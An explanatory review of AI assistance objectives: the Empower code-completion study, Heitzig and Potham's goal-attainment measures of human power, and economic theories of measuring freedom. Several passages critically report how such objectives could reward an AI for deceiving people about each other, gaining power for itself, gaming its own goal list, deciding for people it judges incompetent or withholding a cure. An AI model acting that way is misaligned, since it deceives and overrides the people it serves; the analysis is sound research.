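In the simulations, another language model played the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. Ellis and colleagues trained three smaller models as assistants, using the simulated programmer's own attempts at 4,138 competition problems. They tested each pair of assistant and simulated programmer on 554 new problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of programming puzzles. The competing assistants included untrained models, with and without a limit of ten tokens, and models trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

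| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | With the best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row, though its lead in the fifth is about the size of the statistical error. It also came first on a second measure, which reduces the credit for a correct program according to how much the programmer had to read and write. Accepting a suggestion is a poor sign that it helped. When Llama-3.3-70B worked with the smallest Llama assistant, it accepted 31.7% of Empower's suggestions and 53.7% of those from the untrained assistant with a ten-token limit, yet it solved far more problems with Empower.

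The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline, but the paper's detailed results do not support that number. The average gain across the three assistants ranges from about 88% to 117%, depending on the baseline and the simulated programmer. The abstract of the version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 omits the 192% figure.

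The gains in the simulation are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Ellis and colleagues report no score for the simulated programmer working alone. The programmers were larger models than their assistants, so some assistants may have made them worse, and Empower may have led by doing less damage. Second, the simulated programmers could not change code once it was in the program, whereas real programmers often delete code. Wrong suggestions were therefore permanent, which favours an assistant that suggests code only when it is highly confident.

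In the study with real programmers, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python exercises, either a walk across a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent up to 25 minutes without help, then up to 15 minutes on the same exercise with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The assistants were Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower and the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, which had done well in a pilot study.

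Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. The abstract reports this difference as a 31% higher acceptance rate, which is a relative increase on a low base. Participants also deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, compared with 12.9 with the other assistant.

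The Empower assistant interrupted people less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other assistant made about 333, averaging 82. Participants preferred Empower even though they seem to have accepted less text from it. Multiplying the suggestion counts by the acceptance rates gives an estimate of about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the other assistant.

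This is good evidence that people like an assistant that suggests less and is right more often. It is weaker evidence that empowerment is the reason, because the two assistants also differed in training, in length and in how often they made suggestions. Unlike the simulations, the user study did not include models trained to write a fixed number of tokens, so it cannot separate the benefit of stopping at the right place from the benefit of stopping early. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations. At $\eta = 4$, a continuation needs a probability of only one in sixteen, which a 20-token suggestion can meet if each token has a probability of about 0.87. Participants had also worked on the exercise alone before using either assistant, so they probably knew what they wanted to write, which is when completing predictable text is most useful. Ellis and colleagues do not report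 whether participants solved more of the exercises, and a preference for an assistant does not by itself show that it left them able to do more.

### From predictable to unimportant

Empower does not ask the programmer what she wants, but it still involves some guessing about her goals. To predict her next line, a model has to infer from her code what she is trying to do, and the assistant's written instructions tell it to infer what she wants next. The method is goal-agnostic in that nobody specifies a list of goals or a reward. Its advantage over ordinary goal inference is that it acts only on confident guesses and stops when its confidence drops.

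The more important assumption is that people don't need to make their predictable choices themselves. At a wedding, the words "I do" carry almost no information, because nearly everyone who gets that far says them, but no couple would want an assistant to say them on their behalf. The words matter because of what would follow from saying something else, which entropy does not measure. An unpredictable choice can also be unimportant. A programmer might call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", and because the model cannot predict which, the rule leaves the choice to her as though it were a design decision. In a program where nothing is deleted, the later text always reveals the name she chose, so the formula counts her choice fully as influence over the future.

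The model may also predict what most people would choose rather than what its user would. The lay summary of the 2026 version describes training on text that the assistant is confident "every human would write". Suppose nearly all programmers round a payment to the nearest penny, but one has a contract that requires her to round down. The assistant will confidently fill in the usual rounding, which is a formality for most people but an important decision for her. People with unusual needs will meet this problem more often, because a model that has learned from many people's habits is least accurate about theirs.

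Such errors do little harm in a code editor. The programmer sees each suggestion before it enters her program and can refuse it with a keypress, so she loses only the time it takes to read it. Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the method to assistants that infer when a person would predictably take an action and then take it automatically. Such an assistant might renew a subscription because its owner had renewed it every month for three years, even though she had decided to cancel it this month.

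## The case for measuring power by the goals a person can reach

Empowerment, whether potential or effective, measures how much a person's actions change the future, regardless of what she might want from it. A rival proposal measures her power by how many different goals she could attain if she came to want them, which an assistant can estimate without knowing which of those goals she has now.

The proposal comes from Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher. It is inspired by Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges welfare by what people can do and be. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives a set of formulas and a small experiment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from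 axioms, which are conditions Heitzig and Potham think any acceptable measure should meet.

Heitzig and Potham's assistant, like an empowerment maximiser, needs a model of what actions do. It also needs a model of how a person would act if she had any given goal, including the mistakes she would make. Goal inference uses a similar model of human choice to work back from a person's actions to her goal. The assistant instead takes each goal on its list, predicts how the person would act if she had it, and estimates how likely she would be to succeed.

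### The chance of attaining one goal

In this theory, a goal is a set of states of the world. For example, the goal "being at home" is the set of all states in which the person is at home. The only condition on the list of goals is that every possible state must belong to at least one goal.

The goal-attainment capability $C(s,g)$ is the discounted probability that a person who starts in state $s$ and pursues goal $g$ will attain it. It is 1 if $s$ already belongs to $g$, and 0 if the interaction has ended without success. In every other state, it depends on the next state $s'$:

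$$C(s,g) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C(s',g)\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what might happen next, given how she would act to pursue $g$, how the assistant acts, and how other people act across all the goals they might have. The discount factor $\gamma_h$, between 0 and 1, lowers the value of goals that take longer to reach.

For example, someone wants to get to a café two corners away. At each corner she turns the right way with probability 0.9, and after a wrong turn she never finds it. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.99, her capability at the last corner is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. One corner earlier it is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.891, or about 0.794.

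The calculation uses her likely behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour, so it avoids the lottery problem that Turner and colleagues conceded in their own measure. A realistic model of the person does not assume she knows the winning number, so her calculated capability of winning stays tiny.

Heitzig and Potham list six axioms for capability. The most important is that capability now should depend only on the probabilities of the different capabilities one step later. They prove that the axioms require an average over next states. The axioms don't determine whether to transform the numbers before and after averaging. Heitzig and Potham could have settled this with stricter axioms, but they thought it more honest to take the simplest formula that works and call the choice pragmatic.

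### Adding up the goals

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list, $\mathcal{G}_h$:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}_h} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

If a person can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty, the sum is $k$ and her individual power is $\log_2 k$ bits. The formula follows from several axioms. Neutrality requires every goal to count equally. Another axiom requires that lowering all capabilities by the same factor not change which situation ranks higher, and this leads to an exponent on $C$. The logarithm comes from requiring power to add up across unconnected parts of life.

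An axiom that Heitzig and Potham call reliability preference requires the exponent $\zeta$ to be greater than 1. Under this axiom, a person's power must increase if some capability moves from a goal she is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain. Suppose one person can attain two of four goals with certainty and the other two not at all, while another has an even chance of attaining whichever of the four she pursues. With $\zeta = 2$, the first has $\log_2 2$, or one bit of power, and the second has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25)$, or zero.

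If we do not know which of the four goals a person has, her average chance of success is one half in both situations. The reliability preference axiom favours the situation in which some goals are certain to be achieved and others are hopeless. This suits people who need to plan, but it does nothing for someone whose goal is hopeless. It also gives an assistant that follows the formula a reason to secure the easier goals at the expense of the harder ones.

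The axioms require only that $\zeta$ exceed 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who fully controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs has $+\log_2 k$ bits of power, and with $\zeta = 2$ a person who faces the same outcomes at random has $-\log_2 k$. The argument rests on mathematical tidiness rather than evidence about people, and several of the results below depend on this choice of $\zeta$. Coverage would rule out negative power, because the present state would always count as one attained goal. The worked examples relax coverage by counting only future outcomes, so power can be negative in them.

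### Several people and the long run

Most of the earlier work on assistance concerned a single user. Heitzig and Potham want an objective that an AI system could apply to a whole population, so they combine everyone's individual power into present aggregate power:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The sum runs over all people $h$. Someone with little power adds a lot to it, and the minus sign turns a large sum into a low score. The main axiom is inequality aversion, a standard principle in welfare economics. It requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raise the score, provided the stronger person does not end up with less than the weaker one. The parameter $\xi$ sets how strong this aversion is. Another axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the score unchanged, which keeps the focus on the people with the least power.

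When $\xi = 1$ and two people have one bit each, $P$ is 0. If one of them loses her bit, $P$ falls below 0 no matter how much the other gains. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ for this reason and compared it to protecting a minimal individual right.

The protection weakens as the population grows. Suppose three people have one bit each. If the system takes away one person's last choice and raises each of the others to three bits, $P$ rises from −0.58 to −0.32. A corollary in the 2026 paper shows that no gain to $k$ others can make up for the loss of one person's last bit if $k$ is at most $2^{\xi}-1$. Protecting that person against gains to a million others requires a $\xi$ of about 20, and at that value the score depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

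The formula also has the odd consequence that a newborn lowers $P$ no matter how good her prospects are, because each person adds a positive amount to the sum. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human will cause problems in very large settings.

Long-term power, $L$, then takes in the present moment and every later one. For one possible course of events from time $t$ onwards, the first step is a discounted total, $X$, which is larger the less power people have along the way:

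$$X = 2^{-\eta P(s_t)} + \gamma_r\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+1})} + \gamma_r^2\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+2})} + \dots$$

The second step averages over all the ways events might go, and a minus sign again turns a large total into a low score:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[X^{\rho}\right]$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the system's own discount factor, $\eta$ sets how strongly it avoids sacrificing people's power at one time for power at another, and $\rho$ sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. The axioms also allow a system that is indifferent to such trade-offs and to uncertainty, or even seeks them out. Heitzig and Potham choose the cautious versions because those give the incentives they want.

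The system chooses each action $a$ with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$, rather than always taking the action with the highest expected $L$. Here $Q(a)$ is the long-term power that the system predicts will follow, adjusted for risk. If $\beta_r$ is 5, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They expect their formulas to miss some important aspects of power, and a system that fully maximised the formulas might do the most damage to whatever the formulas leave out. However, soft maximisation means the system sometimes takes an action it predicts will be bad, and in their 2025 supplement they point out that this matters a great deal if one of the available switches destroys the world.

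### How many options to offer

The difference between individual power and empowerment is clearest with a menu, where an assistant decides how many options to give a person. Each option leads to a different final outcome, and she might want any of these outcomes.

The assistant assumes that she chooses according to the Boltzmann model, a standard model of fallible choice. Her probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is how well the option serves her goal. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ rises she picks the best option more reliably. Here the right option has a value of 1 and every other option 0. With $\beta = 2$, the right option has a weight of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and each wrong option has a weight of 1, so each additional wrong option makes a mistake more likely.

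| Options | Chance she picks the one she wants | Individual power ($\zeta = 2$) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power peaks at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, which is 6.4 in this case. An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options forever. Using effective empowerment instead would not help. If her goals vary evenly, she spreads her choices over the whole menu, and a mistaken choice changes the outcome as much as an intended one.

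The conclusion is plausible for choices such as picking from a long list of pension funds, but the figure of six depends on the parameters. At $\beta = 1$ the best menu has about two options, and at $\beta = 3$ it has 19. Lowering $\zeta$ from 2 to 1.5 doubles the best number of options, and as $\zeta$ approaches 1 the limit on menu size disappears. Mistakes alone are therefore not enough to justify a short menu, and the result also depends heavily on the preference for reliability.

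The Boltzmann model also poorly describes how people choose from some menus. In the model, every wrong option attracts the same share of mistakes, however the assistant arranges the list. But someone who knows the name of the song she wants can find it among thousands if they are in alphabetical order. The theory still gives an assistant a reason to sort the list, because if $\beta$ depends on the situation, the assistant can raise individual power by putting people in situations where they choose well.

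### When to ask again before acting

Suppose a person wants the assistant to do either task A or task B, but names the wrong one 10% of the time. The assistant can commit to asking for a set number of confirmations before it acts. Each confirmation has the same 10% chance of error, and if her answers disagree, they start again. Acting ends the interaction, so a mistake is permanent. Each question takes one step, which the discount factor penalises.

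The table shows the results for $\gamma_h = 0.99$.

| Confirmations after the order | Chance that the right task is the one done | Capability for each task | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 1 | 98.8% | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
| 3 | 99.98% | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

Two rounds are best, the order and one confirmation. A second confirmation would prevent few mistakes and take more time, partly because she might fail to confirm a correct order. In Heitzig and Potham's view, an empowerment maximiser would have no reason to ask at all, because its objective does not account for human error.

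With the same numbers, the 2025 version of this example recommended two confirmations because it did not discount the time taken by the first round. The options are so close that this small change in bookkeeping alters the assistant's behavior, though it should not. The best option also depends on the person's patience. With $\gamma_h = 0.9999$, the order and three confirmations are best, but the model includes only the delay and not the annoyance that even someone with plenty of time may feel at repeating herself.

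The proposition also assumes that the assistant's objective counts only the person's present power ($\gamma_r = 0$), which leaves out an incentive to delay. Once the assistant has carried out an irreversible order, the person can no longer choose between A and B, so an assistant whose objective includes her future power gains something by waiting. Heitzig and Potham (2025) note that it would therefore ask more often. They argue that it would obey in the end, because if it never does A, she never had the power to get A. In their example, a binding commitment guarantees that it obeys.

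### Why the assistant would label its buttons

Heitzig and Potham also find a reason for the assistant to make binding promises about its behaviour. In their 2025 example, a person has two buttons, and the assistant can do A or B. It can commit to doing A if the person presses one button and B if they press the other, it can leave the buttons unlabelled, or it can do a task without asking.

If she knows what the buttons do and never makes a mistake, she is certain to reach whichever goal she has, and her individual power is one bit. Without labels, she presses a button at random and has an even chance of getting what she wants, so her power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.25)$, or −1 bit. If the assistant does A itself, her power is $\log_2 1$, or zero bits. The assistant labels the buttons because that gives her the most power.

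However, it does so only if it considers her competent enough. With $\zeta = 2$, labelled buttons score above zero only if she presses the right one more than 71% of the time. If the assistant expects 70%, doing A without asking scores higher than letting her choose, even though this makes half of her possible goals unattainable. Heitzig and Potham state that the result holds only if she is sufficiently rational. But a person who gets her way 70% of the time would have good reason to object to an assistant that decided for her, especially if it had underestimated her.

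The general theorem in the 2026 paper avoids this case by assuming a single, perfectly rational person and a system that always takes the best action. It also assumes that the system can commit to any fixed policy and that the person's goals do not concern the commitment. The proof starts from the policy the system would follow without committing. If the system commits to that policy, its behaviour stays the same, but she now knows what to expect. She can therefore do at least as well as before for every goal, and usually better for some. Since the measures at every level rise with capability, the commitment cannot lower long-term power.

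A complicated policy is too long to explain in full. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system with a few buttons could group similar goals and assign each button the policy that serves one group best. The person would still choose for herself, and the behaviours she chose among would be broad enough to describe on a label.

### Behaviour they expect but have not proved

The results on menus, confirmations and commitments are mathematical propositions about very small worlds, as is the result on whether the system would let people pause or destroy it. Heitzig and Potham (2026) list other likely behaviours as hypotheses, without formal analysis. One is that the system might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. The 2025 supplement does work through simple examples of some of these behaviours.

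They expect the system to follow social norms that help most people attain their goals. For example, if people expect others to drive on the right, a system that drives on the left will cause collisions, which reduce people's power. They also expect the system to usually divide resources equally, except when a resource gives increasing returns. In one example, two people share a resource, and each person's power in bits is the square of her share. With $\xi = 1$, the best division gives the whole resource to one person. The axiom of inequality aversion permits this because it applies to power and not to the resources that produce it.

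The system would also be cautious about providing anything people could use to harm themselves. The 2025 example is a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds a goal she can attain, but taking it removes almost all the others. If she has about a hundred attainable goals and the system's discount factor is 0.99, it provides the pill only if it estimates that the chance of her taking it at any given step is below one in a million. Few people would object to withholding the pill, but the same form of calculation applies to a car or a climbing rope, though with a less strict threshold because these open up many more goals. The calculation treats a person's considered decision to do something irreversible the same as an accident.

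### False beliefs that raise people's power

The most troubling of these examples involves deception. Two people each have a single goal and can either cooperate or defect. The table gives their chances of success.

| What they do | Chance for each person |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 and 3/4 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 1 for the defector, 1/3 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1/6 and 1/6 |

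A person does best to cooperate if they expect the other to defect, since 1/3 is better than 1/6, and to defect if they expect the other to cooperate. If both expectations are correct, one person defects and the other cooperates.

Suppose the system can influence what they believe about each other. It could tell each that the other will defect. Both would then cooperate, both beliefs would be false, and each would have a 3/4 chance of success. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, aggregate power is −1.8 bits, compared with −3.3 if they know the truth, so the system has a reason to deceive them both.

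Heitzig and Potham say that the better result might justify the manipulation, and both of their papers leave open whether such effects are undesirable. As a remedy, they suggest penalising the system for any gap between what people believe about others and how others are likely to behave. This penalty would have to be added to the theory, because capability depends only on the probabilities of what happens, so a false belief that leads to success counts as much as a true one.

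The promise-keeping assistant is therefore less reassuring than it seemed. The theorem about commitments shows only that, with one person present, the assistant has a reason to be open about its own behaviour. When two people's interests conflict, the same objective can reward lying to them about each other. People who discovered the lie might also stop trusting the assistant, and so be less able to use it in future. An assistant that looked far enough ahead might take this into account, but only if it expected them to find out.

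### One experiment, with one simulated person

The only experiment in the two papers took place on a small grid. A simulated person was trying to reach a square behind a locked door that she could not open. The assistant was not given her goal and treated every open square as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the program learned how the simulated person would act to pursue each possible goal. In the second, the assistant learned by trial and error which of its actions raised long-term power. Heitzig and Potham set $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$ and $\beta_r = 5$, with both discount factors at 0.99. In all five training runs, each from a different random starting point, the assistant learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

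The last step is the most interesting because a robot standing in the doorway would have made the unlocked door useless. The experiment shows that the formulas can produce a helpful sequence of actions without a reward for any of the steps. But opening the door also increases the number of squares a person can reach, so an empowerment maximiser with a long enough horizon would have much the same reason to do it. The experiment therefore does not show that goals are a better basis for assistance than empowerment. It also could not test inequality aversion, menu size, confirmations, commitments or deception, because it involved only one person who needed one door opened.

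Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large settings where safety matters, and for independent researchers to look for ways the approach fails. They have promised a paper on estimating the measures in worlds too large for exact calculation.

### Who draws up the list of goals

Calculating individual power, like inferring goals, requires a model of human choice and a list of possible goals, and either can be wrong. It skips only the step of deciding which goal a person has.

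The list of goals matters because every goal on it counts equally. Suppose a modeller lists a thousand goals for listening to music, one for each song, and a single goal for seeing a doctor. An assistant with time to repair either the stereo or the telephone needed to call the doctor would repair the stereo. The same problem arises for the prisoner with the radio. Capability has no fixed horizon, so a key to the cell counts for more than it does in a one-step calculation of empowerment, because it brings every goal outside the cell within reach. But whether the key outweighs 1,024 stations still depends on how finely the modeller divides the goals inside and outside the cell.

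Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list of goals. As an alternative, they suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. This removes the arbitrary choice of what to list, but it brings back the difficulty with empowerment, because every distinguishable state counts again, whether or not anyone would care about it. The measure then depends on the level of detail in the model of the world instead of on the list.

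*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), a follow-up paper, proves theorems linking individual power to empowerment. It does not claim that either is a safe objective by itself, and it mentions a companion manuscript on how a system that maximises attainment can game the choice of its own list of goals.

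The model of human behaviour is just as open to error. A system that overestimates people's competence will also overestimate their power, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which they compare to wishful thinking. Underestimating people's competence leads to an assistant that decides for them. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham deliberately made part of the model unrealistic by assuming that people expect the worst action the assistant has not ruled out, because this encourages the assistant to make commitments. The 2026 version replaces this assumption with more general beliefs. A model that designers have adjusted to produce good behaviour may be useful for that purpose, but its estimates of power are then a weaker guide to what people can really do.

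Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise between their approach and goal inference. The assistant would start with equal weights for all goals and adjust them as it learned what people wanted. The faster it learned, the more it would serve people's present wishes rather than increase their power in general. Weights could make access to a doctor count for more than access to a thousandth song, but they would also bring back the risk that the assistant guesses wrong about what people want.

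## The case that counting options does not measure freedom

Economists ran into the problem of the thousand songs long before anyone designed an assistant around a list of goals. They wanted to judge economies partly by how much freedom people have, so they needed a way to tell which of two sets of options offers more freedom. Standard economic theory values a set by its best option alone. Sen (1987) pointed out in *Freedom of Choice* that this has the odd consequence that a shopper loses nothing if every basket of goods she could afford disappears except the one she was going to buy.

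In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen imagines a woman called Natasha who would choose to go out for the evening, but whose authoritarian rulers order her to go out. She does what she would have chosen, but not freely, and most people would say that she has lost something. Empowerment captures this loss, because Natasha has one bit of empowerment one step ahead if she can go out or stay in, and zero if her rulers decide for her. But her empowerment is also zero if they order her to stay in, which is worse for her because she misses her evening out as well.

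### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed how little it takes to end up counting options. They started from three axioms:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. If we add the same new option to two sets, the one that offered more freedom before still does, and the same holds if we take the option away again.

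They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Only ranking by number of options satisfies all these assumptions.

A café menu shows why. By the first axiom, a menu with only tea offers as much freedom as one with only coffee. By the third axiom, they still tie if we add milk to both. Likewise, milk alone ties with juice alone, and they still tie if we add coffee to both. So tea and milk tie with coffee and milk, which tie with coffee and juice. We can keep swapping drinks this way, so all menus of the same length tie. By the second axiom, tea and coffee offer more freedom than tea alone. By the third, this remains true if we add milk to both, so any menu of three drinks offers more than any menu of two. Repeating this step shows that a longer menu always offers more freedom.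 *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the full proof.

Pattanaik and Xu described counting as a "naive principle", so their theorem is mainly a warning about what the axioms imply. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to find out which one is responsible for the result. If the axioms require only that an extra option not reduce freedom, the one new ranking they allow is a tie between all sets. If we also drop the part of the third axiom about taking options away, they allow rankings that count options only up to some limit. With a limit of five, for example, a sixth drink adds nothing. None of these rankings depends on which options a set contains. Foster concludes that the first axiom, that all single options are equal, matters most.

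One-step empowerment satisfies the same axioms in a world without randomness, where it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. A single outcome gives zero bits, a second raises the total to one bit, and adding the same new outcome to two situations does not change which ranks higher. If each option has its own distinguishable outcome, empowerment ranks sets of options exactly as counting does, because a logarithm rises with the number. Objections to counting as a measure of freedom therefore also apply to empowerment, unless noise or a different description of the world avoids them.

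### Walking home and hopping home

Sen rejected the first axiom. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may walk but not hop, and in the other he may hop on one leg but not walk. He has one option in each case, but he thought it "absurd" to conclude that he has the same effective freedom in both. The objection also applies to larger sets. A woman who must choose among three jobs that would each make her miserable has 1.58 bits of empowerment over her career, the same as a woman choosing among three jobs she would love. If the first woman were offered a fourth miserable job, she would have more empowerment than the second.

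Describing the world differently cannot fix this, because a person with only one possible outcome has no influence over what the sensors record, whatever they measure. Being able only to walk and being able only to hop therefore both score zero. Noise can even make the worse set of options score higher. Suppose each good employer withdraws its offer one time in ten, leaving the applicant unemployed, while the bad employers always hire. Her empowerment over the good jobs falls to 1.43 bits, which is less than her empowerment over the bad jobs. A longer horizon helps when bad options also limit later ones, as an exhausting job may, but not when an option is painful or humiliating and leaves later options open.

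Foster describes a way to account for quality while still counting options. We count all the options that a set makes unnecessary, rather than the options in the set. An option is unnecessary if, whatever preferences the person might turn out to have, the set already contains something at least as good. For example, if a person is certain to prefer walking home to hopping, and hopping to crawling, then a set that contains walking makes hopping and crawling unnecessary.

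| What she may do | Empowerment over how she gets home | Options covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hop | 0 bits | 2 |
| Walk | 0 bits | 3 |
| Hop or crawl | 1 bit | 2 |
| Walk, hop or crawl | 1.58 bits | 3 |

The last column ranks walking alone above the choice between hopping and crawling, which matches Sen's view of the example. Foster shows that this measure ranks sets by their best option if we know the person's exact preference, and becomes simple counting if she might have any preference at all. Much of the disagreement between Sen and the defenders of counting is therefore about how much we know about what a person might want.

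### Eight brands of tomatoes

Counting options also exaggerates freedom when the options are nearly alike. A shop that sells nothing but eight brands of tinned tomatoes gives its customers three bits of empowerment over what they take home, while a shop that sells one brand each of tomatoes, bread, rice and milk gives them only two.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed a theory of diversity that deals with this. Each attribute $F$ that options can share, such as being bread, receives a weight $\lambda_F$. The diversity of a set $A$ is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has:

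$$v(A) = \sum_{F\,:\,F\cap A\neq\emptyset} \lambda_F$$

Here $F$ is the set of options that have the attribute, so the condition under the sum means that at least one option in $A$ has it. Suppose each kind of food has a weight of 1 and whatever is unique to each brand has a weight of 0.02. The first shop scores 1.16 and the second 4.08, because a duplicate adds only the weight of what is new about it.

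Coarser states have a similar effect on empowerment. If the description of the world records the kind of food but not the brand, the first shop gives no empowerment and the second still gives two bits. This is probably the easiest objection to answer, because a modeller has to decide what to record anyway. But the modeller can only merge states completely or keep them fully separate. If seven of the eight brands contain an additive that one customer is allergic to, the difference between brands matters more to her than anything else in the shop, and the coarser description leaves it out.

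When actions have uncertain results, empowerment can count an option as less than a full one. Suppose a canteen offers soup and two brands of cola. If the staff always serve what a customer orders, she has 1.58 bits of empowerment. If they confuse the colas one time in ten, she has 1.29 bits, and if they hand over either cola at random, she has one bit, as though the two were a single option. Empowerment therefore gives less weight to options that people cannot reliably tell apart by their results, which may be very different options. Two tins that differ only in their serial numbers count as separate options because they are easy to tell apart, while two operations with uncertain results may count for less because their outcomes overlap, even though the patient has strong reasons to prefer one.

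### Options that matter more than others

The prisoner's radio raises a different difficulty, because a key to the cell would matter more than extra stations, however varied. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who proposed the axiom about single options nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu, tried to define which options are significant. Barberà and colleagues explain that, under this definition, an option is significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Jones and Sugden considered the rules that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged.

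Jones and Sugden proved that these two rules contradict the axiom that all single options offer equal freedom, if there is some option that every reasonable person prefers to another. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Under the rules, adding walking to hopping increases freedom, so having both offers more freedom than hopping alone. By the axiom, hopping alone offers as much freedom as walking alone. But adding hopping to walking changes nothing, so walking alone offers as much freedom as having both. Having both would then offer more freedom than having both, which is impossible. Anyone who accepts the two rules must therefore reject the axiom and any measure, such as empowerment, that gives every single option zero.

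A modeller can partly account for significance by recording trivial matters in less detail. Merging the radio stations into "music playing", for example, stops them from outweighing the key. But recording the key's effects in more detail cannot make it count for more than one option when we look one step ahead. A person with $k$ actions has at most $\log_2 k$ bits of empowerment over a single step, however much detail the sensors record, so each action can add at most one to the effective number of outcomes.

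A longer horizon does make the key count for more. This is the best defense of empowerment against the objection about significance, and it works for many things people care about, including health, money and education. It doesn't work for things that matter but don't lead to more options. Someone with a free hour can visit her dying father or try a new café, and the visit may open up no more future options than the café does.

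The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed measuring freedom by the entropy of a person's choices, meaning the uncertainty about which option she will take. If nothing is random and each option has its own outcome, this entropy equals her effective empowerment. Entropy gives little weight to pointless options that people rarely take. If she can walk or hop home, and hops once in 100 times, the entropy is 0.08 bits, whereas her empowerment is one bit. But entropy is the same for three miserable jobs as for three wonderful ones if people choose evenly among them in each case.

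Unlike a count of options, entropy can fall when people gain a better one. Suppose a disease has three mediocre treatments and patients choose evenly among them, which gives 1.58 bits. Researchers then find a cure, 97% of patients take it, and the rest divide evenly among the old treatments. The entropy falls to 0.24 bits, so an assistant that maximised effective empowerment over this one choice would do better by not telling patients about the cure. Sugden noticed a similar effect and found it partly reasonable. If the value of choosing lies in exercising judgement, as John Stuart Mill thought, an obviously superior option gives people less opportunity to exercise it. That is a reason to value hard choices, but it hardly justifies withholding a cure.

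### Options for tastes nobody knows yet

A defender of counting can reply that these examples assume we know what the person wants. The usual reason to keep options open is that we don't. David Kreps gave this idea a precise form in 1979. In his model, a person picks a set of options today and one option from it tomorrow. She cares only about what she ends up with, but she does not yet know what her tastes will be. She values a set $A$ at

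$$V(A) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\max_{x\in A} u(x,s)$$

where $s$ is a possible state of her tastes tomorrow, $p(s)$ is its probability, and $u(x,s)$ is how much she would then value option $x$. For each state, she finds the best option in the set, and she averages over the states.

Kreps asked which rankings of sets could come from someone who reasons like this. He found two conditions that are necessary and together sufficient. Adding options must never make a set worse, and if adding certain options to a set makes no difference, adding them must still make no difference after the set has gained other options. These conditions are weak, so a very wide range of attitudes to freedom makes sense as preparation for unknown tastes, and the theorem does not reveal what a person is uncertain about. Barberà and colleagues give another explanation for the same behaviour. Someone who knows exactly which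 dish she wants may still prefer a restaurant with a long menu because that dish could be sold out.

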